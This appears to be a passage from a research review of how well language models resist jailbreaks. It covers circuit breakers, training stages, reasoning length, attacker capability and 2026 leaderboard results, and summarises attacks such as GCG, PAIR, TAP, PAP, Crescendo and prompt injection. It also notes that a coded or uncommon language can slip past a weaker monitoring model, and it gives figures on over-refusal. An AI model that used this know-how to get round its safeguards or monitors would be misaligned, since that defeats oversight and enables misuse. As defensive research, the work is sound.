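| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Transferred TAP prompts | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |

Circuit breakers gave much broader protection than R2D2. In the same tests, PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time against R2D2 and 23.3% of the time against Mistral with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers lowered scores on general ability tests by less than 1%.

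A simple monitor achieved most of the reduction in attack success that circuit breakers did, without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the original model's activations to stop replies that looked harmful, and set it to interrupt harmless conversations about as often as the circuit-breaker model refused them. Averaged over plain requests and four attacks, the success rate against Mistral fell from 80.6% to 14.3% with the monitor and 11.2% with circuit breakers. For Llama 3, it fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the monitor and 3.1% with circuit breakers. However, the attackers did not know about the monitor or try to evade it.

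Circuit breakers failed against attacks tuned to them. The original paper reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for an attack on the numerical representation of the prompt's tokens. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) raised both to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. An ordinary user of a closed model cannot run this attack, because it requires changing numbers inside the model, not just the text. But the reinforcement learning attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also succeeded 100% of the time, and it produced readable prompts.

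These results show that a determined enough attacker could get past the defense, so the gains in the table don't apply in the worst case. The training could still have made the attacks take more effort. To find out, researchers would have to run the same adaptive attacks against the original models and compare the effort required.

### Robustness at different stages of training

Developers usually fine-tune a model in several stages, and the last stage does not necessarily produce the most robust version. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage. The first version is the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The second had supervised fine-tuning, the third also had DPO, and the fourth added reinforcement learning in which a program determines the reward, for example by checking whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

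The table shows how often each attack succeeded within ten steps on 200 HarmBench behaviors in the June 2026 test.

| Tulu 3 8B after | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Robustness to all three attacks peaked after supervised fine-tuning. The two later stages erased 40 of the 50 points gained against templates and more than half of the gain against PAIR. The computation an attacker needed to reach a 50% success rate with templates also fell, from 52.4 to 25.7 TFLOPs.

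Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO may have overfitted to preference data with few adversarial examples, and that reinforcement learning may have made careful refusals a lower priority. They did not test either explanation, but their results agree with the Tulu developers' report that safety declined after the second stage. The tests covered only harmful requests. If the second version was robust partly because it refused too much, some of the later decline could be a useful correction.

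*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training without any harmful content can weaken safety. A version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on 1,000 science and math reasoning examples could reason its way into answering harmful requests. Adding 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data largely restored the model's safeguards.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared DPO with several methods that adjust a model's activations, using the same base models. DPO gave the lowest attack success rates under two jailbreak templates, both before and after further fine-tuning on harmless data. But that fine-tuning raised the attack success rate against DPO-trained models by an average of 27 points, more than for any other method. The measured benefit of a training method can therefore depend on whether testing takes place before or after further fine-tuning.

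### When safety training helps against one attack and hurts against another

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B and SafeRL, a version of it given additional reinforcement learning for safety. The additional training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and the templates' from 86% to 83%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The average over the three attacks rose only from 73% to 75% because these large changes nearly cancelled out.

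The researchers point out that SafeRL's training used adversarial prompts in natural language, while GCG often finds strings unlike anything in that data. This could explain why the training did not help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. Beyer and colleagues had earlier found that safety-trained models often avoid the "Sure, here" opening that GCG aims for, which if anything should make them less vulnerable. The cause is unclear. GCG also ran for only ten steps, and a longer search might have given a different gap.

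The benefit also varied by topic. Under template attacks, SafeRL did much better than the ordinary model on harassment, but attackers gained more success per unit of computation against SafeRL on cybercrime and other illegal activities. Reaching a 50% success rate took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that uneven training data is the cause, because some safety datasets contain more than three times as many examples of some harms as of others. A benchmark with many harassment behaviors would therefore make this training look more effective than a benchmark with many cybercrime behaviors would.

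### Training models to reason about rules

In deliberative alignment, developers train a model to work out how safety rules apply to a request before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how researchers create the training data. They sort requests by type of harm and give each one, with the relevant rules, to a stronger reasoning model. That model writes out its reasoning and a reply, and the researchers train the target model on both.

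This approach can do much better than conventional safety training on the same base model. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared the two methods on Mixtral and a Qwen model, using jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT. The figures are percentages of safe replies, so higher is better.

| Training | Mixtral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 72.8% |
| Conventional safety training | 67.0% | 59.5% |
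| Training to reason about policies | 94.0% | 95.4% |

The improvement carried over to jailbreaks even though the training examples contained none. Conventional training made Mixtral 16 points better but Qwen 13 points worse. The researchers suggest that the additional training may have overridden safe behavior Qwen had already learned.

However, the conventional runs may understate how well conventional training can work. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) tried several versions of supervised fine-tuning and found that the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, mattered more than the choice of examples or the amount of computation. A badly chosen learning rate for the conventional method could make a new method look better than it is.

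*SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) reports even higher scores after using reinforcement learning to reward safe reasoning. This training raised the share of attacks that a model resisted from 84% to 100% on WildJailbreak, a fixed collection of jailbreak prompts. The paper also tests the model with GCG, PAIR and TAP. Because WildJailbreak's prompts are fixed, the perfect score is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

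It is also unclear whether the reasoning itself provides the protection, because the training data contain both written reasoning and new answers, and either could account for the gain. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), researchers still do not know whether longer thinking helps models resist adversarial prompts or whether the attacks steer the reasoning toward compliance early on. Training two copies of a model on the same answers, one with the reasoning and one without, would help separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answers.

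### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model can lower its attack success rate just by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Safety training is therefore an improvement only if it lowers the attack success rate without increasing over-refusal, or reduces over-refusal without raising the attack success rate.

Llama 2 7B was more robust than Vicuna 13B, but it also refused over 60% of the harmless requests in the 2024 tests by Chao and colleagues, compared with 9% for Vicuna. Both models come from Llama 2 bases, so the difference in fine-tuning probably explains most of both gaps. Some of the requests were borderline, and developers might reasonably disagree about whether a model should answer them. Despite its high refusal rate, Llama 2 was still vulnerable to random search.

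Circuit breakers caused a much smaller increase in refusals of harmless requests. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Circuit breakers also cut Llama 3's average attack success rate across all of Zou and colleagues' tests from 38.1% to 3.8%.

XSTest, another common test of over-refusal, would have been misleading for the circuit-breaker models because Zou and colleagues had included its prompts in the training data. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* therefore retrained the models without those prompts before comparing them with other methods.

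R2D2 also lost some general ability. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational skill. Mazeika and colleagues list a score of 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model, while Zou and colleagues list 7.6, so the estimated loss ranges from 0.5 to 1.6 points, depending on the baseline.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared several training methods on the same models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version of consistency training teaches a model to reply to a disguised request as it would to the plain one, and another teaches it to have similar activations for both. Training on replies reduced jailbreaks much more, while training on activations sometimes made the model slightly more helpful. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often reduced jailbreaks at least as much as training on replies did, but it also reduced helpfulness more.

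On Gemini, both DPO and consistency training on replies made the model much less likely to answer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Part of this loss came from how the researchers chose their settings, and some milder settings for consistency training preserved more helpfulness but improved safety less. They also tested each method alone, whereas developers usually add examples of harmless requests that look suspicious. The researchers expect a suitable mix of this kind to reduce the over-refusal.

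## Does the capability of attacker and target predict success better than size?

Parameter count is only a rough guide to capability, meaning how well a model does on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam on subjects from physics to law. Llama 2 70B and Qwen2.5 3B both scored about 33%, although the Llama model has more than 20 times as many parameters.

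Within a family, larger models are usually more capable. Qwen2.5's scores rise from 16% at 0.5 billion parameters to 63% at 72 billion, so a trend with size in that family could equally reflect capability. Size and capability diverge mainly between families and generations, where safety training also differs.

### An experiment with over 600 pairs of models

Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open language models to attack 29 target models, and tested over 600 of the possible pairs. The targets were open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families and closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

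The researchers used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, four attack methods in which a language model writes readable prompts. PAP rewords a request using persuasion techniques, and Crescendo works toward the harmful request over several turns. The attackers tried to elicit the first 50 behaviors in HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each. A behavior counted as a success if HarmBench's judge accepted any of the replies, and the researchers kept the result of the best attack for each pair of attacker and target.

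Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first removed the attackers' refusals. This changed each model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 4 points. In Hofer and colleagues' prompt-injection tests, safety-trained attackers also sometimes refused to write the injections.

More capable models were better attackers. Averaged over all targets, the attack success rate rose almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score (rank correlation of at least 0.84). Hofer and colleagues also found that stronger attacker models wrote more effective injections. Part of the trend may reflect basic competence rather than skill at persuasion, because an attempt counted as a failure if the attacker could not format its prompt as required. The smallest models also often became incoherent or repetitive when the researchers removed their refusals.

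More capable models were also harder targets. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target declined gradually as the target's score rose toward 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and fell quickly above that.

Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that jailbreaking may depend on persuasion and want developers to measure that ability before release. The correlation is weak evidence that persuasion matters, because capable models do well in nearly every subject and a multiple-choice exam does not test persuasion directly.

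The judge, the model that graded attempts during the attack, mattered much less than the attacker. In PAIR runs with two fixed attackers, the success rate over 25 attempts hardly changed across a range of judges. A better judge helped only when the attacker had to choose a single prompt.

### Reading the capability curve

The researchers express both scores as log-odds. For a score p between 0 and 1,

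logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fit a straight line for each target:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The slope k measures how quickly success changes with the capability gap, and b determines the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The median line across targets, excluding the Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

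Suppose an attacker scores 62% and a target scores 80%. Their logits are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The line gives 1.73 × (−0.90) − 0.79 = −2.34, which converts to a success rate of about 9%. The table repeats this calculation for other targets and for an attacker scoring 89.8%, the score Panfilov and colleagues assume for a human.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR, attacker scoring 62% | Predicted ASR, attacker scoring 89.8% |
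|---|---|---|
| 45% | 60% | 97% |
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 80% | 9% | 64% |
| 90% | 2% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |

An equally capable attacker succeeds on about 31% of behaviors, so matching the attacker's capability does not make a target safe. A deployed model can also become easier to jailbreak as attackers improve. If the best available attacker's capability score rises from 62% to 80%, its predicted success against a target scoring 80% rises from 9% to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend testing deployed systems again whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

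The exact curve depends on the choice of attacks and requests. Stronger attacks raised it and made it steeper. The researchers ran PAIR on 50 requests from ClearHarm, a collection of unmistakably harmful requests. Every attacker did better there than on HarmBench, but the curves kept the same general shape. With PAIR alone, the correlation between attacker capability and success was 0.67 on HarmBench and 0.62 on ClearHarm, noticeably weaker than when the researchers kept the best of four attacks.

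### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues predict from this curve that human testers will become less effective as models surpass human capability. The last column of the table illustrates the prediction, with the success rate falling from 64% against a target scoring 80% to 11% against one scoring 95%.

No humans took part in the experiment, and the strongest attacker scored only 62%, so the forecast extends the curve well beyond the attackers used to fit it. Small differences between high exam scores also change the forecast a lot. Going from 90% to 95% widens the gap by 0.75, almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. If part of the rise from 90% to 95% came from familiarity with the exam, the forecast would exaggerate the gain in robustness.

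People also learn between attempts in ways these attackers cannot. As Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, someone who finds a trick for one behavior can reuse it on others or share it. In 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, human testers collectively outperformed an automated search. The forecast is more plausible for one person alone than for a community that pools its discoveries.

### Is it the target's capability or its safety training?

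The evidence about attackers is stronger than the evidence about targets. When many attackers are tested on the same target, its safety training stays constant, so differences in success must come from the attackers. But the target's capability score also stays constant, and in the formula it only moves the line up or down. A good fit for a single target therefore cannot show whether the target's capability matters. Testing that requires comparing targets, which differ in safety training as well as capability.

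Target capability accounts for 83% of the variation in the highest success rates (R² = 0.83), but only after Panfilov and colleagues exclude four models: Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B. All four were much more robust than their capability would predict. The researchers suspect this is due to Llama 2's tendency to over-refuse and Llama 3 8B's adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

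Leaving out these four removes the best evidence for the effect of training. Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, for example, share a pretrained model and score almost the same on MMLU-Pro (26% and 27%), but Vicuna is much easier to jailbreak, a difference that capability cannot explain. The 83% therefore describes how well capability predicts robustness among models without unusually strong safety training.

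The steep drop in success beyond the attackers' own capability depends almost entirely on closed models, because none of the 22 open models scored above 63%. The closed models were also newer, and their developers probably put more work into safety. Several differences in testing could have made the drop look steeper than it was:

- The researchers did not use Crescendo or PAP on closed models, although these two attacks did better than PAIR and TAP on the more robust open ones.
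- Only the most capable attackers used TAP against closed models.
- The researchers measured open models' MMLU-Pro scores without letting them reason step by step, but took closed models' scores from a public leaderboard or from developers, so the capability gaps may be too large.

One result does favor capability. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the success rates against closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. If the closed models' safety training had been far more effective than Qwen's, attacks on them should have succeeded less often than the curve predicted. However, the missing attacks could have raised the success rates against the closed models and made the match worse.

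The curve applies only to attacks in which one language model is used to jailbreak another. It doesn't cover GCG or random search, which have no MMLU-Pro score to compare with the target's. Llama 2 7B, for example, resisted Panfilov and colleagues' attackers unusually well but was highly vulnerable to random search.

Panfilov and colleagues mainly compare how well different benchmarks predict attack success, rather than comparing capability with parameter count. Their results show that capability is a good predictor of how well a model attacks, but they don't establish that it predicts a target's robustness better than size does once safety training is taken into account.

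### Earlier models showed a weak trend in the opposite direction

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the rank correlation between capability and safety scores across the models. They also estimated training compute for most of the models as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

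They reversed the attack success rates so that a higher score always means a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models were less robust.

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI (deliberately difficult reasoning questions) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AdvGLUE (questions with altered wording) | 0.66 | 0.69 |
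| Handwritten jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| TAP | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| GCG | −0.28 | −0.09 |

ANLI and AdvGLUE are described as adversarial benchmarks, but models do well on them by answering correctly, so their scores unsurprisingly track capability. A developer could raise these scores by building a more capable model and then present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined could be used this way.

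Jailbreak scores did not have this problem. If anything, the more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues cite this result as agreeing with their own, but the two trends are opposite. The correlations are weak, and with 26 models only the one for TAP is statistically significant on its own. Capability was a somewhat stronger predictor than training compute, which is more closely related to size.

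The targets' capability may explain part of the negative trend. Some of the 26 models were very weak, such as a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and may have failed to follow a complicated jailbreak or to write a harmful answer. The attacks were also fixed prompts prepared on other models, so they could not adapt to each target as PAIR does.

### A competition among leading models

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the competition covered 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office or a shopping service. Some attackers typed directly to the agent, while others used prompt injection,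 so the results cover more than jailbreaks.

The organizers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. More capable models tended to be a little more robust, with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but quite different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and more capable, but not proportionally more robust.

The paper describes the correlation as limited. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that, in the same competition data, scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). That is a correlation of about 0.31. If the figure covers the same 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

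One would also expect a weak correlation in such a narrow group of models. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to o3, while the competition included only models that were among the most advanced at the time. When models are similarly capable, differences in safety training can easily outweigh the effect of capability. Similarly, height predicts basketball skill quite well in the general population but much less well among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall.

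The Institute concludes from its wider testing that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. It also describes how capability could make a system easier to attack, since a user might write in a code or an uncommon language that the main model understands but the weaker model monitoring the conversation does not.

### Does longer reasoning make a model more robust?

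Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it reason longer before it answers, without changing its size or training. Varying the reasoning time provides a better-controlled test than comparing different models, because the safety training stays the same.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. Some tasks had unambiguous rules. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42. In most of these tasks, the attack success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer.

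On harmful requests, longer reasoning helped against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, but hardly at all against a language model that could revise its prompt up to 25 times. This attacker soon succeeded at every level of reasoning. It often removed any sign of bad intent, turning a harmful request into one that the target's rules might allow. The judge still counted the answer as a successful attack because it was relevant to the original request. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute these successes to a mismatch between the judge and the target's rules rather than a lack of robustness.

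They also had 40 human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. At each level, the testers continued until they had found 20 prompts that worked.

| Reasoning level | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

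The longest reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts a tester needed, but the averages are imprecise because each level had only 20 successes. Assuming every attempt within a level had the same chance of success, the difference between the shortest and longest reasoning is about two standard errors. Levels 2 to 4 were nearly the same. The test therefore suggests a real but moderate benefit from longer reasoning.

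Extra reasoning also helps open models more with following clear rules than with refusing harmful requests. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning limit of 12 models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As the limit rose, QwQ 32B went from resisting about 35% of prompt injections to about 75%, but the prompt explicitly told the model to ignore other instructions. Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of plain harmful requests regardless of the limit. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning helps less with harmful requests because they are more ambiguous.

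Longer reasoning can even reduce robustness if users can read it. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning text instead of the final answer, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the limit on reasoning length increased. Longer text gives harmful content more places to appear. Developers of closed models commonly hide the reasoning, but anyone who runs an open model can see it.

In the competition, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference for o3-mini.

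McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for these mixed results in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. They propose that extra computation at answer time helps more when the model's training included material similar to the attack. If an attack has thoroughly confused a model, the model cannot apply its rules to the input, however long it reasons.

Researchers tested this idea on models that read images as well as text. An attacker altered the pixels of a picture to make the model produce a particular sentence, while the prompt told the model to ignore any text in the picture. This instruction made the sentence much less likely in a model with extensive adversarial training, made little difference in one with moderate training, and gave no protection to one with none. In a separate test, longer reasoning helped a larger model much more after the researchers adversarially trained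 the part that processes images.

These experiments support the idea that reasoning amplifies robustness from training rather than replacing it. However, attacks on images differ from written jailbreaks, and the experiment with the instruction had only two runs per condition. The idea also explains only some of the text results, because longer reasoning defeated attacks on arithmetic that o1's developers had not trained it to resist.

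### What would reconcile the results

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things. Panfilov and colleagues used attackers that adapt to the target, and a very wide range of models. In that setting, a capable target may recognize a deception that a weaker one would miss. Ren and colleagues used fixed prompts, and weak models can look robust against these because they fail to understand the request. The competition compared models of similar capability, so differences in their developers' safety work could easily outweigh the effect of capability.

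None of the three studies held safety training constant across targets. To do so, researchers could give the same safety training to models of several sizes from one family, then test them with GCG and with attackers of varying capability. Repeating the test with more extensive safety training would show whether such training works better on more capable models, as Howe and colleagues believe.

To separate capability from size, researchers would still need to compare the copies of a model that developers usually save at several points during pretraining. These copies have the same number of parameters, but the later ones are generally more capable. If the later copies resisted jailbreaks better after identical safety training, size could not explain the improvement. Researchers could also compare copies of different sizes with equal benchmark scores to find out whether size has an effect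 of its own.

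## What do current tests of leading models show?

In 2026 tests, none of the prewritten jailbreaks that researchers tried worked on the most robust leading models, but hundreds worked on the least robust. When attackers could adapt to a model's replies, they succeeded against every model at least some of the time. Most of these models are closed and their developers don't publish parameter counts, so the results are more useful for comparing particular products than for measuring the effect of size.

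### What a reusable jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures robustness by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject area. For its AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested models from four developers in June and July 2026. They used 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

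The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques and tested 1,500 combinations of them. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Those that worked on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half moved on to all 72.

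| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. The random and expert combinations worked best in the same subject areas, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

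The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because nobody found a universal jailbreak for either of the stronger models. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Finding no universal jailbreak in a random sample of 1,000 combinations is compatible with up to about 0.3% of all combinations working, which would be hundreds of thousands of jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that search against the live target, such as GCG, because they are expensive, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The zeros therefore show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist ready-made attacks better than the other two do, but not that they would resist a determined attacker. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

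The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every subject area tested. According to the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. Most of those found at random worked in only one area, and even the expert found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement puts the cost for cyberattacks alone at $24.

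### Single attempts and persistent attackers

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. It covers 54 models and uses both single prompts and longer conversations to seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. These are the results for three models released in November 2026:

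| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one successful chemical weapons jailbreak after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack models without knowing which one they face. Hiding the names makes the comparison fairer, because skilled participants cannot all concentrate on one company's models. In the contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, which included 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

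The average break rate does not show how much attackers differ in skill. In Gray Swan's figures for 26 models, 2.8% of the 5.7 million messages participants sent broke a model, and only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded.

People who spend several hours trying to jailbreak a model can do much better than those who make a single attempt. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. In under 12 hours, it obtained from each of them feasible plans for a bombing or an attack on the power grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO's summary does not identify which product produced which plan.

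GAO's results are consistent with FAR.AI's finding that the Claude and GPT models withstood its attacks. GAO needed only one usable plan from each product, while FAR.AI required a single jailbreak to work on most requests in a subject area. GAO's testers also worked with earlier versions and had hours to spend on each product.

Cisco's researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%, and no model resisted completely (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

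Most of these tests cover weapons and cyberattacks, the areas where developers have worked hardest on safeguards. Models may be much easier to jailbreak on other topics. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. A good score on a weapons test is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse to help with, say, fraud or harassment.

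### Newer versions are not always more robust

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybersecurity to hate speech. Franco published results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Claude Fable 5.1. A jailbreak counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

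All three models faced TAP and the persuasion attack PAP.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

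Fable 5 was the most robust model, and the newest model was the least robust. Fable 5.1's combined rate was three times that of the version it replaced. Each combined rate comes from 15,652 attempts, so chance cannot explain the differences.

However, Franco also changed the attacker, using a newer language model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1. If that model was a better attacker, Fable 5.1 would look less robust than it is. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks about equally, but the increase was much larger for PAP. This argument is not very convincing, because PAP gets no feedback from the target and so may depend more on how well the attacker writes.

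Franco also writes that the TAP gap between the two Fable models disappears when only attempts that got a reply are counted, but the results show rates of 9.74% and 12.07%. A stronger argument is that TAP's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49% between the two versions, which a better attacker would not cause. Fable 5.1 therefore seems to have changed in ways that affect robustness, but it is unclear how much of the overall increase came from the model. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would help settle the question.

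The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable because both faced the same attacker. But much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from not replying. When Fable 5 did reply, TAP succeeded about as often as against Opus 4.8. Blocking a harmful request is a success for a safeguard, so the lower attack success rates still matter for preventing misuse. However, Franco did not measure how often the models blocked harmless requests.

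Some of the empty replies may have come from filters outside the model. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Fable 5 to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It made them more cautious than those for earlier models, knowing that they would also block some harmless requests. This fits Franco's results by category. The combined success rate for cybersecurity was 9.24% against Opus 4.8 and 0.28% against Fable 5, a far bigger improvement than across all categories.

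The ranking also depends on the type of request. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded, and Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% did. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, although it was the most robust overall.

Testers also tried fixed techniques, such as encoding the request, about 47,000 times each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These succeeded only 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. This agrees with FAR.AI's finding that prewritten attacks failed against both models, and suggests that testers who use only such attacks will miss most of the remaining weaknesses.

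FAR.AI's results for Grok were similarly mixed. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some other models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

A model's score can change from month to month under the same name. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security vendor F5 Labs, listed GPT-5.5 with a security score of 65.35 in June 2026 and 78.47 in July (higher is better). OpenAI may have changed the model or its filters, or F5 may have changed the test, so comparisons between closed models should use results from the same month and test version.

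In a report on 15 closed models, Cisco (2026) recommends that developers publish success rates for each type of attack with every release. Those rates would have shown Fable 5.1's increase under PAP, which its overall rate partly hides.

### Almost perfect refusals, almost perfect jailbreaks

A model can refuse every plain request and still have almost no resistance to jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, in May 2026. The model blocked 100% of direct requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area. Preparing the attacks took a person about 15, 45 and 150 minutes.

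FAR.AI found nearly the same pattern in November with Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% under attack.

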